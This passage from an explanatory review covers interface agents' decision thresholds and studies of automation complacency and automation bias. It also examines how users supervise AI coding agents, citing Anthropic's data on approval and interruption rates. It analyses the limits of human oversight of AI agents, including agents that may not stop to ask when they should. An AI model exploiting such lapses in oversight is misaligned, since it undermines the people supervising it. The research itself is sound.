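The rule also shows what users assume when they choose a threshold by feel. If asking isn't an option, someone who tells an agent to act only when it is at least 90 percent sure is treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. Users may find that ratio easier to judge than a confidence level.

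David Kurlander, also at Microsoft Research, argued in the panel statements *Compelling Intelligent User Interfaces* (Birnbaum, Lieberman and colleagues, 1997) that the burden of verifying and correcting a program's inferences can be prohibitive. His objection fits into the same calculation. Suppose checking reduces the value to the user by 0.2 every time the program acts, whether or not it was right. The gain in the first example falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.8 to 1.0, and the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.71. If the burden of checking equals the gain from a correct action, the program should never act unasked, however likely it is to be right.

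Horvitz's rule depends on accurate utilities and probabilities. LookOut came with default utilities, which users could change, but nobody can measure exactly how bad an unwanted window is for a user. The probabilities can also be wrong. LookOut first learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If only one message in ten in a real inbox is about scheduling, a program that still assumes one in two will greatly overestimate the probability. When it estimates 80 percent, the correct figure would be about 31 percent, which is below both thresholds in the example. LookOut went on learning from its user's mail, which could correct such an error over time.

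### Asking, and what an interruption costs

An agent can also ask the user whether to act. Horvitz added this option by giving utilities to two more outcomes, asking a user who wants the action and asking one who doesn't. Asking usually does less harm than taking an unwanted action, but it is worth less than taking a wanted one. This produces two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and another between asking and acting. They divide the range in the same way as tell-me and do-it, but they follow from the harms and benefits of each outcome.

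To continue the example, suppose that a question is worth only 0.4 when the user wants the appointment, because answering takes a little effort, and loses 0.1 when the user doesn't. Asking becomes better than waiting at a probability of 0.1/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.20, and acting becomes better than asking at 0.78. If the loss from an unwanted action is 3.8 instead of 0.8, the lower threshold stays at 0.20 but the upper one rises to 0.95, so the program should ask in many cases where it would otherwise have acted.

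However, asking is not always the cautious choice. If a user is so absorbed that an unwanted question has a value of −0.5 and a wanted one only 0.2, and the other values stay as in the first example, asking is never the best option. The program should wait below a probability of 0.57 and act above it. A designer who makes an agent ask whenever it is in doubt assumes that questions disturb users little and that users will keep reading them carefully.

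Horvitz tried to make questions less disruptive by timing them better. He measured how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The time rose with the length of the message, slowly at first and then steeply, before levelling off. LookOut used this curve to delay its offer until the user was likely to be ready for it. In its spoken mode, an animated character asked whether the user wanted an appointment, and the user could say "sure" or "go away". If the user did not answer, the character waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

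LookOut could also do less when its guess was less certain. If it couldn't find an exact date in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. A wrong guess was easy to correct because the user was at least near the right page. Users who wanted no interruptions could run LookOut in manual mode and have it put a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in. This let them observe its decisions without letting it act, much as Maes wanted people to do with a new agent.

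Horvitz published the timing data but no comparison between people who used LookOut and people who scheduled meetings by hand. The derivation shows what an agent should do if its probabilities and utilities are right, but his paper doesn't show whether LookOut's were good enough to help anyone.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Horvitz had worked on a similar problem in Lumière, a Microsoft research project that began in 1993. Its prototypes used the user's background and recent actions, the state of the program and the words in any typed question to estimate what help the user needed. They combined this evidence using Bayesian models, which revise the probability of each possible need as new evidence arrives. The team ran "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software, to find out which evidence mattered. According to Horvitz's project page, *Lumiere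 Project*, these studies revealed distinctions that the team later built into the models.

Microsoft shipped the project's work in parts. The component that interpreted typed questions appeared in Office 95 as the Answer Wizard. Office 97 introduced the Office Assistant, a cartoon character, best known as a paper clip, that offered help and was soon widely scorned. A Microsoft Research page, *The Lumiere Project*, describes the prototypes as the basis for "components of" the Office Assistant, a narrower claim than saying that Lumière became the Assistant.

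Lumière's assistance window had a "volume control" that let users change how probable a need had to be before the program offered help. *Making Agents Less Annoying*, a paper on the manners of on-screen characters, finds this ironic given the Office Assistant. It notes that a person whose help is declined doesn't turn somersaults for half a minute before leaving.

Horvitz's calculation shows the serious point of the joke. In the example above, the penalty for an unwanted question was 0.1, and the program could ask at a probability of 0.20. If the character is so tiresome to dismiss that the penalty rises to 0.5, the program should not ask below 0.56. A character that is slow to leave should therefore appear much less often. The Assistant's unpopularity is evidence against frequent, intrusive offers of help, but since only parts of Lumière reached the product, it isn't good evidence against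 weighing penalties and probabilities.

In the 1997 panel statements, Horvitz wrote that simpler techniques can often match complex ones, and he warned researchers against using inference to get around a poor design. He still thought more sophisticated methods were worthwhile when uncertainty about what the user wants is unavoidable.

### An agent that only suggests

Henry Lieberman of the Media Lab avoided most of these calculations by building Letizia, a web-browsing agent that never had to decide whether to act for the user. In *Autonomous Interface Agents* (1997), he used Letizia to argue for a principle he called "suggest rather than act". He thought there was some justification for many people's fear that an agent will make a bad decision without their consent. He concluded that agents of this kind work best where no single decision is critical.

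Letizia ran beside the browser Netscape, where the user read pages as usual in the left-hand window. It recorded the pages the user chose and built a profile of interests from words that were frequent on those pages but rare elsewhere. While the user read, it examined all the pages one link away from the current one, then those two links away, and showed the promising ones in a window on the right. When the user moved to another page, it started again from there. The user could accept a suggestion by browsing in Letizia's window or decline it by doing nothing.

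This search complemented the way people browse. Someone following links tends to go deeper along one path and can miss a better page close to the starting point. Lieberman gave the example of a person who often reads about France and jazz and is now looking at a calendar of events in Boston. If a French jazz festival is announced a couple of links away, Letizia can point it out before the user thinks of searching for it.

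In Horvitz's terms, Letizia made the loss from a bad suggestion very small. If a good suggestion gains 0.6 and a bad one loses 0.02, a page is worth showing when the probability that it is good exceeds about 0.03, so almost any plausible page qualifies. Letizia could therefore use a crude measure of interest. Lieberman contrasted it with a search engine, which has one chance to give a good answer. Letizia could make a rough guess and improve on it a moment later.

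Letizia's window takes up space, though, and Lieberman acknowledged that some users would find it distracting or feel obliged to look at every change. Suggestions also leave the work with the user. That suits browsing, where choosing what to read is much of the point, and other tasks in which the user wants to make the choice. It helps less with tasks the user wants to be rid of, such as filing sixty messages a day, because the user would still have to accept sixty suggestions.

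### Fixing the choice in advance

Thresholds let an agent act on one message and ask about the next. In recent work on AI agents, researchers have also proposed setting an agent's general level of independence in advance, on a scale. Such scales are older than the agents of the 1990s. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

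*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites Maes and Lieberman for the early vision of agents that learn people's preferences and work on their behalf. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and divides it into five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How agent and user share the work |
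|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans. The agent helps when called on, or suggests an action and waits for approval. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. |
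| 5 | Observer | The agent never asks. The user can read its logs and switch it off. |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 3, the agent may ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it chooses a bulleted document itself and asks only for confirmation. The same model with the same tools can work at either level because, in their view, the developer decides how much autonomy an agent has, and this doesn't follow automatically from the agent's capabilities.

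Maes's mail agent doesn't fit on one row of this table. With the thresholds in the earlier example, it files the digest on its own but only offers to file the next message, so its user is closer to an observer for the first and an operator for the second. A fixed level is easier to understand and to check from outside, since everyone knows beforehand when the agent will involve its user. But an agent at a fixed level still needs a rule for individual cases. At level 4, for example, something has to determine which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues let users list some of these actions in advance and leave open how to identify the rest. Horvitz's rule is one possible way to do so, if developers can find usable numbers for it.

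*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five levels for regulated work, distinguishes between needing a person's approval for an action and being able to undo it. The need for approval depends on how the designer has set up the agent, while the ability to undo an action depends on the action itself and how much work it takes to reverse. With Maes and Kozierok's higher do-it threshold for actions that are hard to reverse, the difficulty of undoing an action helps determine whether a person must approve it.

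Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its level. This fits poorly with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability, because a more capable agent will need less help and so receive a higher level. The test measures how independently an agent can work on those tasks, whereas the thresholds of the 1990s were meant to determine how much independence its user should allow.

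## How people lose track of what automation does

A confidence threshold determines when an agent acts, but agent designers of the 1990s had little evidence about whether users would notice a wrong action. Psychologists and engineers who studied chemical plants and aircraft cockpits had much more.

The classic description of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It examines what remains for people to do after engineers have automated an industrial process. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to check that the automatic control is working and take over if it isn't, and automation makes both jobs harder.

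The operator stops acting and so gets less feedback. People who run a process by hand keep a mental picture of its current state, made up of the predictions and decisions they have already worked out. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who only watches doesn't have that picture when they suddenly need it.

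The operator also checks less. Even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore use alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working, and operators pay little attention to a system that has run well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

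Operators' manual skills also fade when they go unused. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the practised operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would not have.

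When something goes wrong, the operator has to take over. The process is probably behaving oddly, so controlling it takes more skill than usual, but the operator has less skill, little information and no time to think.

Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person can. Bainbridge added that the person so replaced can't check those decisions as they happen, only judge whether they look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", and more practice would not solve the problem. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise on a real fault.

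Her paper draws on other people's studies and on examples from industry, and some of its claims rest more on plausible argument than on measurement. Experimenters tested several of these claims over the next sixteen years.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with a total of 40 people. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), appears to describe the first experiment in more detail.

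Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while a program monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The program normally detected and corrected them. When it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press the right key. The experimenters told everyone that the program was not completely reliable.

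For half the participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (56.25 percent). For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. On average, both groups therefore had the same number of faults left to catch.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later one. Participants whose program varied were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while those whose program was constant continued to miss many more. In the last twenty minutes the experimenters switched the program off to simulate a total failure, and the constant group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

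Whether the program caught 87.5 or 56.25 percent of the faults made no significant difference within the constant group. Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. This is a problem for Maes's argument that users would learn how far to trust an agent by watching it. Participants had two hours to watch a program that behaved consistently, and the consistency seems to have made them check less, even when the program missed nearly half the faults.

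The second experiment in the 1993 paper removed the other two tasks. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. In these experiments, people became complacent only when they had other tasks to do.

A fault occurred about every 40 seconds on average, far more often than in any real cockpit. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still be a problem with automation that is at least 99 percent reliable, but two hours at a personal computer isn't enough to establish that.

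### When an aid stays silent

Researchers use the term "automation bias" for two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't signal it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction even though better information contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999).

Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a target with a joystick and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on the map. Forty of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a false instruction on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

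Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. The aided students also followed 65 percent of the false instructions.

Skitka and colleagues wrote that students without the aid outperformed those who had it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the full scores in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, are more mixed. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure for false instructions in the unaided group comes from subtracting the other two rows from the total.

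| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a false instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve others. They did better overall if all events counted equally, but slightly worse if each of those twelve counted twice as much as an ordinary event. In a cockpit, an unannounced fault could matter a hundred times as much as an ordinary event.

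An aid that pressed the buttons itself, working alone, would have scored 88. The students, who were there partly to catch its mistakes, caught nearly half of them. But they also failed to respond correctly to five events that the aid had announced correctly, so they added almost nothing to the score.

The students underrated the aid. It announced 94 percent of events, but their estimates averaged about 81 percent. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. The aided students found the experiment as difficult as the unaided students did, and their joystick tracking was no better.

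Skitka then looked for remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. A second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction didn't help, and neither did telling people in training that they must verify. Only explaining the two kinds of error beforehand helped. This reduced the number of false instructions people followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but didn't affect how many silent failures they missed.

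Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) described simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, and afterwards they wrote that the message alone would not have been enough to justify doing so. In a related study of pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots they would be held accountable had no significant effect.

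In a review of this research, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected to calling such errors "over-reliance" because the word suggests a bad attitude that training can correct. They argued that several mechanisms cause these errors, and that training doesn't affect some of them. Skitka's second experiment fits this view, since most of its instructions to be careful had no effect.

### Too much reliance and too little

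People can also rely on automation less than they should. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways of dealing with it. Use is an operator's decision to turn automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, as the students did when they followed false instructions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without considering how it will affect the people involved, and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain. Bainbridge had described that last failure in 1983.

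Disuse often follows false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley blamed designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose a mail agent flags urgent messages in an inbox where one message in a hundred is urgent. It catches 95 percent of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 6,000 messages, it flags 57 of the 60 urgent ones and 297 others, so about five flags in six are false. After a few weeks the user may well stop looking at the flags and miss urgent messages the agent caught, even though it is working as its designer intended.

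The two failures call for opposite remedies. Warning users about an agent's mistakes may reduce misuse, but it can also lead them to abandon an agent that does the job better than they do. By the scores in the table, students who refused the aid because it was sometimes wrong would have done worse overall, assuming no event was much more serious than the others.

### Taking over after a failure

In Bainbridge's last step, the operator has to take control. Researchers call a person who can no longer do this well "out of the loop". In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions from stored rules. They varied the person's share of the decision-making from all to none, and then made the system fail.

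After the failure, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to reach decisions. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including poor vigilance and changed feedback, and concluded that a shift from active to passive processing was the most likely. People who had left the decisions to the system had mostly taken in the facts on the screen but understood less of what they meant. This closely matches Bainbridge's point that operators need conclusions they have worked out themselves, as well as readings.

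Whether it helps to keep a person partly involved depends on which part of the task the person keeps. Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested thirty people on a simulated control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They split the task into monitoring, thinking up options, choosing one and carrying it out. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the chosen option, but when it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions recovered worse. Having the computer choose among options lowered people's workload and raised their awareness of the situation. Performance was worse when person and computer thought up options together than when either did it alone.

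Short breaks from manual work may do no harm. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults spend ten minutes doing everything by hand, ten with one task automated, and ten by hand again. They found no lasting loss on the return to manual control. Bainbridge worried about skills that go unused for months or years, which laboratory sessions like these can't test. The result does offer some support for one of her remedies, letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift.

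Even an active, alert and well-trained person can lose track of which mode the automation is in, and so not know what it is doing. This can lead to a "mode error", an action that would be correct in one mode but is carried out while the system is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied these errors among airline pilots in the 1990s. They stressed that newer cockpit systems could change modes without any command from the pilot, for instance on reaching a set altitude, which made the current mode much harder to follow.

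The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992 is the best-known example. The crew were descending towards the airport at night. They probably wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which at a typical approach speed means losing about 850 feet a minute. But the same knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, and the autopilot was in the rate mode, so entering 33 commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The display showed "33" for that rate and "3.3" for the angle. The aircraft hit a mountain and 87 people died. The investigators could not prove what the crew had intended, and SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists the crash in its slides as a "possible" mode awareness error. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate of descent in four digits.

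Maes and Kozierok's mail agent also had modes, since it did nothing, made a suggestion or acted depending on its confidence. If it stopped offering to file a mailing list's messages, it might have become less sure and be leaving them alone, or it might have passed the do-it threshold and be filing them itself. The user would have done nothing to cause the change and would have to check the agent's report or the folder to find out which had happened.

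### Norman's objection

In *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that these failures came from poor feedback rather than from too much automation, which many of his colleagues blamed.

His main example was a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its outer engines over the Pacific in 1985. The aircraft began to pull to one side, and the autopilot compensated more and more strongly. The crew had little sign of any of this. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

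Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to a human co-pilot instead. The captain would not have been flying the aircraft in that case either. But a co-pilot who had to keep turning the wheel further to one side would have mentioned it, and the captain would have started looking for the cause. Norman concluded that automation had reached an awkward intermediate stage, in which it was powerful enough to take over work from people but could not handle every abnormal condition or comment continually on what was happening, as a colleague would.

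Several findings support Norman. Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it can no longer be controlled, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The change to the Airbus display is the kind of repair Norman had in mind. In the 1992 complacency experiment, the clearest signal on the screen, a green light marked "OK", stayed on even when the program had missed a fault.

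But feedback doesn't explain everything. In that experiment both groups had the same gauges and the same green light, but one group caught far more faults. Skitka's students followed false instructions even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. Information that contradicts the automation helps only if people look at it and give it enough weight. The shift from active to passive processing that Endsley and Kiris reported also matters, because a person can see everything on the display without working out what it means.

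Norman could reply that by feedback he meant something like his imaginary co-pilot, who speaks up at the right moment about something unusual, and not a gauge in a corner of the screen. None of these experiments tested an aid that did this, so they leave his strongest claim open. They do count against the weaker idea that people can safely supervise an automated system as long as all the relevant information is displayed somewhere.

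### From the cockpit to the inbox

Norman wrote about software agents in a 1994 article, and people have compared agents with aviation automation ever since. A recent blog series, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's paper to office workers who monitor AI agents. But unlike pilots, who are trained for failures and stay at the controls, the user of a mail agent has had no training and is doing something else.

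Lack of training is probably the less important of these differences, since nearly all the pilots in the simulated engine fire shut down a healthy engine despite years of training.

It matters more that the user is busy with something else. In the 1993 experiments, people became complacent only when they had other tasks, and people use agents so that they can do other tasks. This suggests that delegating creates the condition in which monitoring fails. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance hardly applies to someone who isn't watching. The relevant measure is how often the user checks on the agent, which none of the cockpit experiments recorded.

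In other respects the user of an agent is better off. Someone who finds that a mail agent has been making mistakes can switch it off and take their time filing the messages by hand, a skill that doesn't fade. The participants in the complacency experiment had ten seconds to respond. The comparison with the cockpit is closer when time is short. The Kasbah agent that sold the ace of spades for 79 went from refusing a better offer to accepting a worse one in nineteen seconds, too quickly for an owner who was doing something else to step in.

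Of these findings, the one about silent aids carries over best to software agents. If a mail agent files an account-closure warning among the weekly digests, its user is likely to make an omission error and miss the warning, because they rely on the agent to flag important messages and it hasn't flagged this one.

A gradual decline in reliability can be equally hard to notice. Tan and colleagues recently pointed out that when automation becomes less reliable without any signal, people have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while doing their own task. A mail agent could decline in this way after its user changed jobs.

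Agent owners at the Kasbah symposium showed no sign of complacency, since they kept adjusting their agents. But the agents were new to them, and the complacency experiments suggest that people check less only once they are used to an agent that behaves the same way every time.

### How people supervise agents now

Better data now exist on people who have used an agent for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how programmers supervise Claude Code, its agent for writing software. By default, users must approve each action before the agent takes it. They can turn off this requirement, and they can interrupt the agent at any time.

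Every action was approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions, and in more than 40 percent among those with around 750. By itself, this increase looks like the decline in checking that Bainbridge described, but more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

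Anthropic interpreted this as a change of method, with new users approving each step and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, was less impressed and reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but nobody interrupted in 91 percent of turns.

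We can't tell from the interruption rate alone whether these users are complacent. Parasuraman and Skitka planted the faults in their experiments, so they knew how many faults people had missed. Anthropic counted the interruptions but didn't know how many mistakes users should have caught. If experienced users give the agent harder work, as the company thinks they may, its mistakes could have increased faster than the interruptions. Users who used to refuse a bad action when asked may also now have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so some of the increase may be the same supervision in a different form.

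Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Most commonly, in 32 percent of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted when they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Less intervention can also be justified. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants, so the drop was not necessarily complacency, because the agent had become more reliable.

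For other firms' agents, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones, which suggests that people supervise complex work less. The estimates came from the company's Claude model, which sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats them as upper limits. Much of the difference may be because approving every step of a long task is impractical, but long, complex tasks are also the hardest to take over for someone who hasn't been following them.

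On balance, the evidence suggests that experienced users of Claude Code oversee it in a different way, but it doesn't show whether the new way catches as much as the old. Anthropic uses the findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Skitka's experiments lend the conclusion some independent support, because errors did not fall when participants were prompted or ordered to verify each instruction.

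These programmers are also more like pilots than like Maes's users. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions found that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. They can test what it produces, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns, which give people the most time to do something else, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic warned that people may supervise differently in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

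Claude Code also does some of what Norman wanted from a co-pilot, because it stops to ask questions. It does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex work it stops to ask more often than its users interrupt it. This is better feedback than any autopilot of the 1980s provided, but it raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails. Anthropic acknowledged that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and users who have learned to wait for its questions will find it hard to notice when it fails to ask one it should have.

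## What delegation does to the user's own judgement

In the cockpit studies, automation did harm when it made a mistake that nobody noticed in time. Some critics of software agents thought an agent could harm its user even when it worked as designed, by weakening the user's skills or slowly changing what the user wanted.

In *Agents of Alienation* (1995), the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". His main charge was that agents lead people to diminish themselves. He also had practical complaints, but he thought believers could always answer those by promising better agents.

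### Lanier's argument

Lanier made this charge again in a shorter piece for *Wired* magazine. Taken together, *Agents of Alienation* and Lanier's *My Problem with Agents* give the following argument:

1. An agent acts on a model of its user, and the model is far simpler than the person.
2. People defer to a program that they believe to be smart and autonomous.
3. People are much more flexible than programs, so when a person doesn't fit the model, the person does most of the adapting, often without noticing.
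4. As the person comes to fit the model better, the agent's guesses look more intelligent, and the person defers to it more.
5. The person therefore gives up interests and ways of acting that the model can't represent, and mistakes the result for a clever agent.

Maes wanted users to decide how far to trust an agent by watching its predictions, but these may become more accurate either because the agent has learned about the user or because the user has changed to suit the agent. Suppose six in ten of the articles someone reads are about travel. An agent that predicts "travel" every time is right 60 percent of the time. If it then fills the screen with travel articles, and the reader comes to choose travel nine times in ten, it is right 90 percent of the time without having learned anything.

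Lanier saw the same ambiguity in the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. If judges begin to fail, the machines may have become smarter or the judges may have become less discerning, and he thought the test couldn't show which.

He offered little evidence that people really adapt in this way. He told readers to watch how people using the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, simplified their notes and favoured tasks that fitted its database, such as "Call Mom!" Credit ratings were a better example, since many people already arrange their lives to suit the crude databases that rate them. But a good rating gets people loans, which is a strong reason to adapt. A mail agent's user gains only a few more correct suggestions by behaving predictably. If the user's habits become irregular, Maes and Kozierok's agent becomes less confident and makes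 fewer suggestions, but nothing pressures the user to return to regular habits.

The argument is stronger for agents that choose what their users see, because nobody can pick an article that never appeared. Such an agent can narrow its user's reading just as well when nobody mistakes it for a person. Lanier thought that people first come to see the computer as a person and then come to see themselves as like the computer, but most of Maes's agents had no face to encourage this, as she pointed out in an interview with Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists.

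Whether an agent narrows or widens its user's interests depends on how it works. Lanier expected an agent to reason from an interest in Balinese ritual to an interest in travel, and from there to a travel game show. Some of Maes's agents worked differently. Firefly recommended films and music that people with similar tastes had liked, so it didn't need a programmer's list of categories. Yenta looked through its user's mail and files for interests, especially rare ones, and introduced the user to someone who shared them. Maes wanted such agents to suggest things their users would not have thought of (Shneiderman and Maes). An agent like Yenta might widen someone's interests, but neither Maes nor Lanier measured whether users' interests widened or narrowed.

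The worry lasted longer than these programs did. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) describes a philosophical analysis by Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, who argued that learning agents can form feedback loops with their users. An agent that learns from people's responses could come to steer them away from what benefits them and reinforce compulsive habits. Maes restricted her work to tasks in which an error wastes a few seconds, but that is the harm from one bad suggestion. If Burr and colleagues are right, thousands of suggestions can do harm together even though none matters much by itself.

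Lanier also said he would be satisfied if users could see and edit the agent's model of them. He added that the program would then no longer be an agent, because he defined an agent as a way of using a program in which the user has given up autonomy. That definition makes agents diminish people by definition, so his argument counts against Maes's programs only if their users stop inspecting them. Her design principles for 1997 included making the user model available to the user. Lanier also recommended Eudora, the mail program that Maes's agent Maxims worked with, as one that encourages people to be smart. He and Maes disagreed less about what designers should build than about what users would do with it. If people behave as they did in the complacency experiments, many will never open the editor for their profile.

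### The car mechanic

Maes also used her example of the car mechanic to answer the charge that agents make their users dumb, which she attributed mainly to Lanier. She conceded that the charge was partly true, since she would never learn about cars, but she wanted to learn about other things instead. That last point deserves weight, because learning one skill leaves less time for others. In Edge's *Intelligence Augmentation*, she described agents as an extension of the user's brain that lets people deal with more tasks and information.

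Lanier worried about people's interests and their idea of themselves. The example of the mechanic doesn't answer that worry, because a mechanic has no say in where a driver wants to go. It answers the simpler worry about lost skills, but only under certain conditions.

Maes herself stated one condition, that a substitute must always be available. An operator who has only monitored a process for years and must take over when it fails cannot get help in time. For some decisions, no expert exists. If an agent has chosen someone's news for five years, for example, no one can tell that person what they would have found important without it.

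The owner must also be able to judge the result without having the skill, and Tomašev and colleagues feared that people would lose this ability to judge. Even car repair only partly meets this condition, since a driver usually can't tell whether the mechanic needed to replace a part. Someone who relies on an agent to follow a research field can see whether the articles it picks are good, but noticing that it has missed an important one takes knowledge of the field that they would have gained by reading widely.

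Finally, delegating a task only makes sense when the user wants the result for its own sake. A teacher sets an essay so that the student will practise writing, not because the teacher needs another essay. Similarly, a mechanic who does the repair is no help to someone taking a course in car repair.

### The essay-writing study

Maes later helped test a case of this kind. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab study with Maes as last author, compared students who wrote essays with ChatGPT to students who wrote without it. The chatbot answered only when a student typed something, so it wasn't an agent in her 1990s sense, but students could delegate the writing to it.

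Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that the team recruited 60 students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston. The students had 20 minutes to answer a question from a college entrance test, such as whether we should always think before we speak. Fifty-four completed three sessions, with 18 in each group. They wore caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain. The researchers used these recordings to calculate connectivity, a measure of how strongly activity in different regions is linked.

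| Group | Brain connectivity | Feeling that the essay was their own | Quoting from the essay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Strongest | Highest | Better than the ChatGPT group |
| Google search without AI answers | Intermediate | Fairly high | No significant difference from the group without tools |
| ChatGPT | Weakest | Lowest | Significantly worse than both other groups |

In a fourth session, 18 of the students changed conditions and wrote again on a topic they had already covered. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and their brain connectivity rose, but not to the level of students who had worked without tools from the start. Those who had written unaided now used ChatGPT and showed better recall and more brain activity. Kosmyna told Education Week (2025) that the timing of such tools could be very important.

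The team suggested that relying on the chatbot builds up "cognitive debt". The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT* defines this as a state in which handing over mental effort makes it harder to build and keep one's own thinking skills.

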